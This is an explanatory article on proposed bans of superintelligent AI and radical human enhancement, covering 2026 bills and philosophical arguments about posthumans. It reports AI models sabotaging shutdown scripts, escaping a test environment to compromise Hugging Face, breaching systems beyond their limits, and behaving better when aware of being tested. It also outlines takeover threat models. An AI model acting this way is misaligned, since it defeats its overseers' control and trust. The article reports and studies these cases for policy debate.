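# Banning Strong AI and Drastic Cognitive Enhancement

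## What a ban on more powerful agents would forbid

A ban on more powerful agents would make it illegal to create, by any means, a being or system able to overpower the people who already exist. It would cover a computer program that outthinks and outmanoeuvres its makers, and also a person whose genes or brain have been altered so much that ordinary people could no longer hold their own. No country has adopted such a general ban. Campaigners and legislators have pursued narrower bans, some on artificial intelligence and some on altering human beings, and the two efforts have been largely separate. In September 2026, bills to forbid the most powerful kind of AI came before both the United States Congress and the United Kingdom Parliament.

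Most technology law governs how people use a product once it exists, but these bills would apply from the development stage. The British bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of artificial superintelligence systems (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The American bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). The sponsors focus on development because they worry that a finished system could defeat the police and the army, in which case nobody could enforce a rule about how its owners use it. For the same reason, both bills would also restrict precursors, meaning resources, skills or lines of research that lead towards superintelligence.

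### Agents, strong AI and superintelligence

An agent is a being or system, such as a person, that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out its own actions. A calculator is not an agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is at most a marginal case. A program that takes an assignment, makes a plan, writes and runs code, and continues until the job is done is fully an agent, and such programs are now common. The distinction matters because a system that takes no actions cannot overpower anybody by itself, however much information it can provide, although a person could use its answers to do so.

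The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Policy writers use it to mean AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, whether or not it has a mind. This includes both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly equals human ability, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds it in nearly all cognitive domains.

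Writers define superintelligence slightly differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, covers systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) describes entities that surpass human cognition in every domain. Read literally, Chesterman's definition is harder to satisfy, because a machine that outperformed everyone at everything except one obscure skill would not meet it.

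The difference between matching human performance and exceeding it matters more in practice. Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, first drew the line at systems that "match or exceed" human performance in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That would also cover AGI. By the time they introduced the bill, the press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentioned only AI that exceeds human performance.

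The bills use "superintelligence" for something much more powerful than the chatbots already on people's phones, but in American politics the word can also mean AI of any strength. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

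### Ordinary and drastic enhancement of people

People already enhance their thinking with education, coffee and written notes. Education in particular makes an enormous difference to what a person can do, but none of these takes anyone beyond the present human range. Other people can still argue with, outvote or arrest even the best-educated person alive.

Drastic cognitive enhancement is a change to a person's biology or brain that raises mental ability far beyond the human range. Nobody has achieved this. Writers discuss routes such as editing many genes in an embryo or connecting the brain to a powerful implant. An embryo edit is a heritable modification, meaning later generations inherit it, whereas an implant affects only the person who has it. This difference matters a good deal to existing law. "Posthuman" is the usual word for a descendant or modified form of a human whose abilities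 lie far outside the human range.

Ordinary and drastic enhancement differ in degree, with no natural gap between them where a legislator could draw the line. A ban that covered tutoring or caffeine would be absurd, and no serious proposal includes either.

### Bans, moratoriums and regulation

A ban, or prohibition, has no fixed end date. The American bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would not end automatically as time passed or research progressed.

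A moratorium, or pause, stops an activity until a set date or until some condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for one in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt construction until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill sets no end date, so the pause could last for months or decades.

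Regulation allows the activity but attaches duties to it. Under the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, proposed in the House of Lords, anyone who trains an AI system would have to give a new authority a record of the third-party data they used and assure it that they had informed consent. That duty would not limit how powerful the system could be.

One piece of legislation can contain all three, and headline writers tend to treat them as one. The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has issued safety rules, and then require the department's approval before a company releases an advanced system. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, rightly objects to treating these as a single demand. Someone could reasonably support the approval rules but think the permanent ban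 is a mistake, or might accept the ban, which would affect no product that its sponsors think exists, but oppose the pause, which would stop work now under way.

### Why few proposals cover both machines and people

Hardly anyone has proposed the general ban described at the outset. The British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid a type of AI system that could render the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police ineffective. The draft deals throughout with chips, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a genetically altered person with the same capacity to defeat the state would break none of its provisions. The American bill is also limited to AI.

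The Statement on Superintelligence was almost certainly meant to be about machines, since its preamble is about AI companies. However, its central sentence does not contain the word "artificial", so on its own that sentence could also apply to enhanced humans.

Proposals to restrict changes to humans mostly concern cloning and heritable modification and leave out AI. Even for humans, they only loosely match the idea of banning more powerful agents. A rule against all heritable changes would forbid correcting a single disease gene, which gives nobody power over anyone, but would permit an implant that made an adult vastly more capable than everyone else.

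Part of the explanation is that different people worked on the two subjects at different times. But a law covering both also couldn't enforce the two bans in the same way. Sanders and Casar want federal officials to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that anyone builds, and no decent legal system could kill a child for being born with forbidden genes.

### From Bill Joy's essay to the bills of 2026

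In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves, and he called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried that intelligent robots might displace humanity and that genetic engineering might divide it into unequal species. His essay therefore came closer to the general ban than most of what followed, though it was an appeal to conscience and contained no draft law.

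Two years later George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who work on law and bioethics, drafted a treaty on human modification, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would have required states to outlaw reproductive cloning and heritable modification, but no group of states adopted it. The three argued that altered and unaltered people might come to see each other as enemies.

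The proposal to ban more powerful AI gained wide attention only in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", as quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), and no government imposed a moratorium.

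The same institute released the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In a short preamble, they acknowledge that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then list the fears behind their demand, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction.

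The range of people who signed drew as much notice as the text. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, and the organisers hoped their names would influence Trump's supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total later reached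 at least 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. That figure shows how widely the petition spread, but it doesn't measure public opinion as a poll would.

Commentators have disagreed about what to call the statement's proposal. Newspapers called it a ban, while the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its headline. Russell, who also signed this statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, it falls between a ban and a moratorium. Like a moratorium, it has conditions for lifting the prohibition, but they are worded as necessary, not sufficient, so a government could meet both and still keep the prohibition in place. Russell's description also slightly understates the proposal, because the second condition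 is public consent, which even a perfectly safe system could fail to get.

AI advanced quickly over the following year, which is the main reason legislators now treat superintelligence as a current issue. By late 2026 AI systems work as agents, sometimes in groups of more than a thousand, and can break into computer networks without a person directing each step. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of their hacking ability had escaped the test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the models were looking for the answers to their assigned task. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, although in those tests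 a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the models connected to the internet. Researchers have also used AI to create new viruses, and AI can automate part of the work of building better AI. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does, strong AI in the policy sense is already on sale, and a ban on all strong AI would mean withdrawing existing products. A ban limited to superintelligence would not necessarily do so.

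Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on the day of Astra's release. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they presented it partly as a way to hold companies to their promises, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would halt or delay work if their safeguards fell behind their systems. They introduced the text on 23 September, and it remains in committee. In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

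Burnham has nonetheless taken up the concern behind it. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. He said that AI which builds better AI without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his proposed remedy, an international agreement on human control, with independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. That is regulation in the terms used here, and companies could still build a superintelligence if they could show that people would remain in charge of it.

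## The argument against creating beings more powerful than people

Campaigners against superintelligence and campaigners against altering the human species have rarely worked together, but they reason in much the same way. Without the references to computers and genes, their argument goes like this:

1. People could create an agent far more capable than any person or group of people now alive.
2. The agent's goals could conflict with theirs.
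3. In that case, people could not restrain the agent.
4. They could never recover what they lost as a result.
5. Nobody should therefore create such an agent until someone has shown that at least one of the four premises above is false.

No single author puts the argument in exactly this form. Opponents need to defeat only one premise, because a permanent loss requires all four to hold. But moderate doubts about each premise are not enough to defeat the argument. Suppose someone puts the chance that a vastly capable agent's goals would conflict with people's at 20 per cent, the chance that people would then fail to restrain it at 50 per cent, and the chance that this failure would be permanent at 90 per cent. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how someone who thinks disaster unlikely could still want to stop the project.

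The premises describe what could happen, but people do many things that could in theory end badly. To justify a prohibition, supporters also need a rule about who has to prove what.

### The burden of proof

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) borrow the precautionary principle from environmental policy in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the article that contains their draft treaty. Under the version they quote, anyone proposing an activity that threatens health or the environment must show that it is more likely to do good than harm. Ordinary law often lets a company go ahead until a regulator or an injured person makes a case against it. Annas and his colleagues argue that legislators can reverse this only by outlawing the activity, so that its proponents have to change the law before they start.

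They add that no scientist or company has the moral right to redesign humans, any more than to design a lethal virus, and they want a body representing everyone on Earth to decide. This second argument is about consent, so it would stand even if somebody proved the change safe. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly asks for public support as well as scientific agreement.

Writers disagree about how much proof is enough. "More likely to do good than harm" is a lenient test for an irreversible step, since a 51 per cent chance of a good outcome would pass it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar sets a stricter test in *Humanity's End*, his 2010 book against radical enhancement. He demands that enhancers make their favoured outcomes "not only possible but also very probable" (quoted in Bronstein 2010, *Book review*).

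Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) opposes broad bans on human enhancement but accepts a burden of proof for superintelligent machines. Bostrom would require a programmer to make a strong case that launching such a machine was safer than the alternative. The alternative matters because refusing to create a powerful agent can also be risky. Annas and colleagues concede this when they say that cloning could save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, though they see no such need now or in the foreseeable future.

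In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne describes how the burden might be met. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that AI scientists have no comparable result and that many are warning of the opposite.

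But physicists already knew the equations that govern a nuclear reaction, while nobody has equations that predict how a mind more capable than its examiners will behave. If lifting the ban requires equally rigorous proof, the ban could last forever. Supporters can reply that this reflects how little anyone understands the danger, not a flaw in the rule. Even so, the choice of standard could decide the question before anyone looks at the evidence.

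### Machines that could overpower everyone

In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case that the first premise holds for AI. He listed 15 abilities in which the AI systems of 2024 fell well short of people, including planning, memory and originality. For 14 of them, he gave at least a 70 per cent chance that developers could reach a high human level by enlarging existing systems or adding known techniques. The exception was sentience, the capacity to have experiences, which he thought an extremely capable system probably would not need. He also noted that the computing power used in the largest training run had grown 100-million-fold in ten years.

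These were personal estimates, but later systems such as OpenAI's Astra have favoured them.

Great ability doesn't automatically give a machine power over people. So far, the most direct link between the two is hacking. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti cites General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The rest of the episode shows that people are still in control. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release, and when it offered the public a scaled-back version, the Trump administration used export controls that led Anthropic to disable both models temporarily.

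An AI's goals could conflict with people's even if it did not hate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers do not write goals into a modern AI but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI might likewise pursue something only loosely related to what its makers wanted, and they might not find out until it had options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to take resources from people and stop them from interfering, because both would help it achieve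 almost any goal.

Unlike evolution, developers can look at the result and try again, but for now they can't look very deeply. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. A company can test how its system behaves, but it can't yet look inside it to see what the system is aiming at.

Browne supports the third premise, about restraint, by contrasting superintelligent systems with nuclear weapons. A superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a bomb can do because it is an instrument. Aguirre puts most weight on self-improvement, which he thinks would lead almost inevitably to intelligences that nobody could control. He quotes Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, who predicted in the early 1950s that thinking machines would soon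 outstrip "our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control.

Browne points out that the world has survived eighty years of nuclear weapons partly by luck, and sometimes only narrowly. After each near miss, people were still in charge and could change their procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave people no such chance to recover. Engineers normally learn from failures, but every system that people can safely test is too weak to defeat them, and the first one strong enough to do so has to work properly on its first try.

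Some of the feared losses are of a different kind. At a minimum, Aguirre expects superhuman AI to cause an upheaval in work and politics too fast for governments to manage. This could happen even if every machine obeyed people, and people could probably recover from it, so it supports caution more than a permanent ban.

### Whether developers could make such machines safe

Most leading AI companies expect to disprove the second premise. They research alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, and they hope to advance in small steps. A company trains a slightly more capable system than the last, searches it for faults while it is still too weak to do lasting damage, corrects them, and then uses it to help check its successor. If every step is small enough for the overseers to follow, there is no sudden leap from a harmless system to an unstoppable one.

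Some of the evidence is encouraging. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles before acting, and that its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made it behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks it is not being tested. This problem would be much worse with a system that understood its tests better than the testers did.

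Miotti argues that even if one scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from building a superintelligence without the solution. This is a good reason for binding rules, but requiring every developer to adopt the solution would address this problem as well as a ban would.

Other critics of the argument doubt that capable machines need goals. A system could design a drug without having the goal of getting it made. Such a system would hardly count as an agent, so the argument would not apply to it. Aguirre partly agrees. He thinks safer, more transparent designs could give people nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without superhuman systems. But customers pay for programs that finish a job unsupervised, and Miotti complains that the leading companies are making their systems as autonomous as they can.

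A goal given by the user can also cause conflict. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several leading models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some of the models sabotaged the shutdown program, in some cases even when explicitly told to let it run. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were also looking for answers to a task that people had set them.

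The models showed no long-term ambition to rule anybody in either case, and people found out what the models had done. These incidents are strong evidence that an AI agent's goals can conflict with people's, at least in small ways, but they don't show whether people could restrain a much stronger system. The step-by-step plan may still succeed, but nobody has shown that it works on machines more capable than their overseers. Supporters of a ban want to see that shown before anyone builds such a machine.

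### A new human species

In the human version of the argument, more powerful beings would arise because parents want the best for their children, without any laboratory setting out to build a rival to humanity. Annas and colleagues argue that once parents could choose a child's entire genome by cloning someone, it would seem impossible to stop them from choosing particular traits. Scientists would then move from copying people to making "better" children. If they succeeded, the altered people would eventually form a new species or subspecies. The article cites the biologist Lee Silver, who predicted that competition between parents would divide humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

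The three expect the new species to see unaltered people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Unaltered people might foresee this and kill the altered ones first. Each side would then have a motive to attack out of fear, even if it had no wish to dominate the other. This part of their reasoning does not assume that the altered people would be impossible to restrain. The first of them would be young and outnumbered, so they might well be the victims.

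Several of these steps are doubtful. A clone of a living person would have abilities within the present human range, so cloning alone would not create anyone more powerful. Legislators also draw lines of the kind Annas and colleagues think impossible. Many countries, for example, let parents use a sperm donor but forbid them to choose a baby's sex without a medical reason. Even the emergence of a new species matters less than it first appears, because the danger comes from hostility combined with a large gap in power, and humans have often enslaved each other without being different species.

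Bostrom replies to the article that every society already contains people of very unequal strength and intelligence. Laws, courts and police exist to stop some from enslaving or killing others, and they work despite this inequality. The tallest 90 per cent of the population, for example, could already band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also thinks enhancement would probably produce many people with different modifications, whose abilities would overlap with those of the unmodified, rather than two separate camps.

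The height example is less reassuring than Bostrom suggests, because being tall gives nobody a decisive advantage over a police force. His general point still holds for modest enhancement, since institutions can cope with inequality as long as no small group can defeat them. Bostrom accepts this limit. He thinks anyone planning to create a being that could take over the planet, alone or in a small group, would be obliged to make sure it had humane inclinations. His example is a superintelligent machine, but the duty as he words it also covers people who would transform themselves.

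Bostrom also replies to a fear he attributes to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, that recognising posthumans as equals would take away ordinary people's dignity. He argues that if dignity means a right to basic respect, giving it to one group does not take it from another. Western societies extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without anyone else losing theirs. This is a persuasive case that ordinary people could grant posthumans the same status, but it barely addresses whether much stronger posthumans would grant it to ordinary people.

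Agar focuses on the large gap that Bostrom sets aside. He accepts moderate enhancement and objects only to the drastic kind. According to the publisher's description of *Humanity's End*, he warns of "tyranny of posthumans over humans".

In Bronstein's account of the argument, people can deal fairly with one another partly because they need one another, and a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees would end that mutual need. Posthumans with very long lives would also have more years to lose in a dangerous medical trial, which would give them more reason to run it on somebody else. Many of the people exposed to such treatment would have had no choice about staying unenhanced. For example, people too poor to protect themselves from malaria would not be offered the technology.

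Agar anticipates the charge that excluding posthumans is a prejudice like racism. Racism harms people who exist, whereas refusing to create posthumans harms nobody, because there are none. This defence would fail once an enhanced child was born, and treating that child as a danger would be ordinary prejudice. A supporter of Agar's view can consistently want to ban the procedure and demand full rights for anyone who results from it.

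### Post-persons

*Humanity's End* is mainly about posthumans who might wrong the people they left behind. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, published three years later, considers beings who would be entitled to harm ordinary people. Moral status is a being's claim to good treatment and to protection from harm. A rock has none, a sheep has some, a person has more, and a post-person would have more than a person.

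The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than personhood. In his view, moral personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer for their own conduct has full moral status, and doing these things unusually well does not raise it. This explains why a brilliant judge and a slow-witted neighbour count equally. By the same logic, an enhanced human would have the same moral status as any other person.

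Agar replies that there might be more than one threshold. He compares them to the levels at a language school, which sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences within a class don't matter, but a student who improves enough moves up. All living humans may be equal only because they are all in the same class. When Buchanan asks what the next class would be like, Agar says that ordinary people cannot describe it, because anyone who truly understood the reasoning that defined it could do that reasoning and would already belong to the class.

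He therefore argues by induction. There are already at least three levels, occupied by rocks, animals that feel, and persons, and there is no limit to how far practical reasoning could improve. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop exactly where humans are.

Three cases are not many to generalise from. Each earlier rise came with a new kind of ability, first feeling and then reasoning about how to act, while enhancement would, at least at first, give people more of the abilities they already have. Agar's claim is also very hard to test, because he expects the next level to be indescribable and so the lack of a description can't count against him.

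Agar argues that ordinary people would lose an important protection if post-persons existed. Most people accept that an extreme emergency can justify sacrificing a few lives, such as those of workers sent into a failing nuclear reactor to save a town. They do not accept killing a person in a medical experiment, however valuable the cure, though they allow such experiments on rhesus monkeys. Agar suggests that persons have this protection because nobody ranks above them, in which case the arrival of post-persons would remove it. "Supreme opportunities", his term for chances to gain a great benefit, would then justify sacrificing ordinary people too. Because humans would be closely related to post-persons, they would be excellent subjects for research into post-person diseases. They could not expect much in return, just as monkeys used in Parkinson's research do not get the resulting treatments.

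Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly morally, so giving them excellent values would not remove the danger. The same would be true of machines if moral status depends entirely on mental abilities. Agar concludes that people should avoid the conflict by not creating post-persons, since nobody has a duty to create them.

Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher, denies both that such beings would have a higher moral status and that creating them would be wrong. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. If status works this way, it is hard to see how creating cleverer beings could make a human death matter less, since the person who died would have had the same feelings and plans without them. This objection seems stronger than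 Buchanan's because it does not depend on there being only one threshold.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, even reverses the ranking. Gray ties moral status to vulnerability and predicts that technologies such as light-controlled brain implants will let enhanced people control their moods and dull their pain. They would then rank below ordinary humans because they would be less vulnerable. Few people would want to use that principle to rank a calm person below an anxious one today. Still, Gray's argument shows how much Agar's conclusion depends on which theory of moral status he starts from.

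In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Thomas Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but finds a flaw in Agar's prediction that ordinary people would end up worse off. Agar bases the prediction on how humans actually treat monkeys, which is often wrongly. But he also assumes that post-persons would never act wrongly, so the proper comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals exactly as they should, perhaps including compensating them for harm.

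Douglas also argues that the value of post-persons' own lives could outweigh any loss. He imagines an observer with godlike powers deciding whether to add humans to a world of animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't obvious that it would be wrong. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, similarly grants that a higher status is possible but disputes that the consequences would be as bad as Agar thinks. Both replies weaken Agar's moral conclusion, but they do less to show that ordinary people, who would make the law, have a reason to give up their own protection.

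### Whether morally better beings would protect people

Other philosophers hope that enhanced beings would be kinder as well as cleverer. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, argues that the best people put others' interests before their own, and that a morally superior being would do so at least as reliably. One of his examples is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector who risked his life to hide Jews beneath the city of Lvov during the Second World War. One objection is that such beings might care only about their equals. Crutchfield answers that concern widens as moral status rises, since humans look after other species far more than chimpanzees do. He concludes that people should create moral post-persons, who could rescue humanity from dangers such as climate change.

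Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, goes further and calls this a duty. He thinks humans' great failing is that they often know what is right and don't do it. Post-persons, as he defines them, would always act on their moral beliefs. He thinks they would probably spare the people who had chosen to create them, and that if they did decide to destroy humanity, their decision would by definition be morally better than humanity's wish to survive. But acting consistently on moral beliefs is an improvement only when the beliefs are sound, and sincere fanatics also act consistently on theirs. Rakić assumes that enhancement would improve people's judgement as well as their willpower, but someone worried about post-persons would want him to prove this.

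*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* argues that only the prospect of wrongful harm gives people a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing, and that people who have become morally better are unlikely to cause such harm.

Robert Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, thinks this debate concentrates on the wrong question. Ordinary people most need to know whether post-persons would sacrifice them, with or without the right to do so. Humans set a discouraging precedent, since they abuse animals on an enormous scale, including apes with as good a claim to be persons as many human beings.

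Moral excellence is also hard to recognise from outside. Crutchfield's other main example of an admirable person is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that Vanier had had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women over several decades. His admirers had known him for years without realising this. Someone trying to certify that an enhanced person was morally superior would face the same difficulty as a company testing an AI system, because good behaviour under observation is consistent with other motives.

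Ordinary people might have little power even if they had equal status and enhanced people meant well. Buchanan's main worry, according to Gray, is that enhanced people would cooperate in ways that others could not follow, just as bridge players can't use a partner who only knows Go Fish. The enhanced might reasonably exclude the unenhanced from important decisions or manage their lives for their own good. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* compares this to how adults exclude children from the political institutions they run. Ordinary people could lose control of their societies without anyone attacking them, and the loss would be as hard to reverse as a conquest.

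### Machines and enhanced people compared

The difference in speed alone makes the argument much weaker for most enhanced people. A genetically edited child would take about twenty years to become a capable adult, and parents, doctors and legislators could see how the first few turned out before there were many more. An AI company can train and release a new system within months. Aguirre estimates that a system needs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to process text as fast as a person, and with faster hardware it can work faster. Nobody has a comparable way to speed up a child's development. With enhancement, people would therefore have more time to notice a mistake and less reason to fear that they could not correct the first one.

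Copying widens the gap, because anyone with the file that contains a trained AI and enough computers can run thousands of copies at once, all with the skills of the original. A clinic can reuse a genetic technique, but each new child still needs a mother, an upbringing and an education. An enhanced criminal who escaped from prison could not make copies of himself and would be in only one place at a time.

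If each new agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one in a hundred is hostile is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A large population of enhanced people would almost certainly include some who wished others harm, and Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that such a minority would misuse science. But the other enhanced people would have had different parents and loyalties, and most could help to stop the offenders. Copies of one AI are not independent. If the original has a dangerous goal, so do all the copies, and none can be relied on to restrain the rest.

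Enhanced people would also be related to the people they might threaten. They would have grown up in human families and would presumably share many human feelings, so a deep conflict of goals is less likely than with a machine, though how much less depends on how greatly they were changed. Bronstein agrees with Agar that there is no evidence that radically altered posthumans would keep human values, and remarks that few humans enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair as apes do. Kinship also did not stop people with better weapons from enslaving others in the past.

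An enhanced person would depend on farmers, doctors, builders and everyone else who keeps a society going, at least until there were enough enhanced people to replace them. AI depends on people too. Miotti points out that the most advanced systems need chips from a handful of companies and data centres that use as much electricity as small cities, which makes them relatively easy to find and shut down for now. A superintelligence that controlled robots and factories might no longer depend on people, whereas an enhanced person would still need food and sleep.

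Enhanced people would also be morally harder to restrain than machines, because officials may destroy a machine but must not kill or imprison people for their genes. If a heritable modification spread through a population, no decent government could remove it by force or forbid its carriers to have children. People would have more time to correct mistakes about human enhancement than mistakes about AI, but fewer acceptable ways to do so.

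For enhanced humans, the premise that people could not restrain the agent weakens most, and the premise about conflicting goals weakens somewhat. This assumes that their abilities remain inside a human body. Agar cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects enhanced people to expand their minds physically, as engineers add transistors to a computer. A person who thought mostly on such hardware could think at a machine's speed, and if the mind could run entirely as software, it could be copied like any other program. The person's human origins would then do very little to protect ordinary people.

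## How a law would define forbidden AI

A legislator who accepts the argument against creating more powerful agents still has to define the forbidden machine precisely enough for a court to recognise it. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, there is no universally agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. In the United States, Trump has ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). An official enforcing a ban on superintelligence there would have to use the same term for the illegal system and for an ordinary spam filter, so the statute's definition would have to distinguish between them.

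Legislators and campaigners have tried to define forbidden AI in four ways: comparing a system's general ability with that of people, assessing what harm it could do, identifying design features such as autonomy, or restricting its precursors. The choice determines what evidence a regulator needs and how early it becomes available.

| Basis of the definition | What a regulator would measure | When the answer is available |
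|---|---|---|
| General ability | Test results compared with those of people, over a list of subjects | After training, with forecasts before it and partial tests during it |
| Power to do harm | Whether the system could defeat the army, police or government | After training, and then only as an expert judgement |
| Design features | How long the system works unsupervised, how many fields it covers, whether it can alter itself | Partly before training, from the developer's plans, though users can add features later |
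| Precursors | Chips, particular skills, or the aims of a research project | Before training for chips and research aims, during or after it for skills |

### General ability compared with people

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw any system that met either of two tests. One compares the system with people, and the other concerns its power to destroy or disempower humanity.

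Within three weeks the sponsors narrowed their definition from systems that match or exceed people to systems that exceed them, and changed how many subjects count. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September used the wider comparison and referred to "a broad range of domains or tasks". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described superintelligence that same day as AI that would "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out machines that only equal people. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under the text introduced on 23 September a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the same test in the House version, which Casar introduced a day later.

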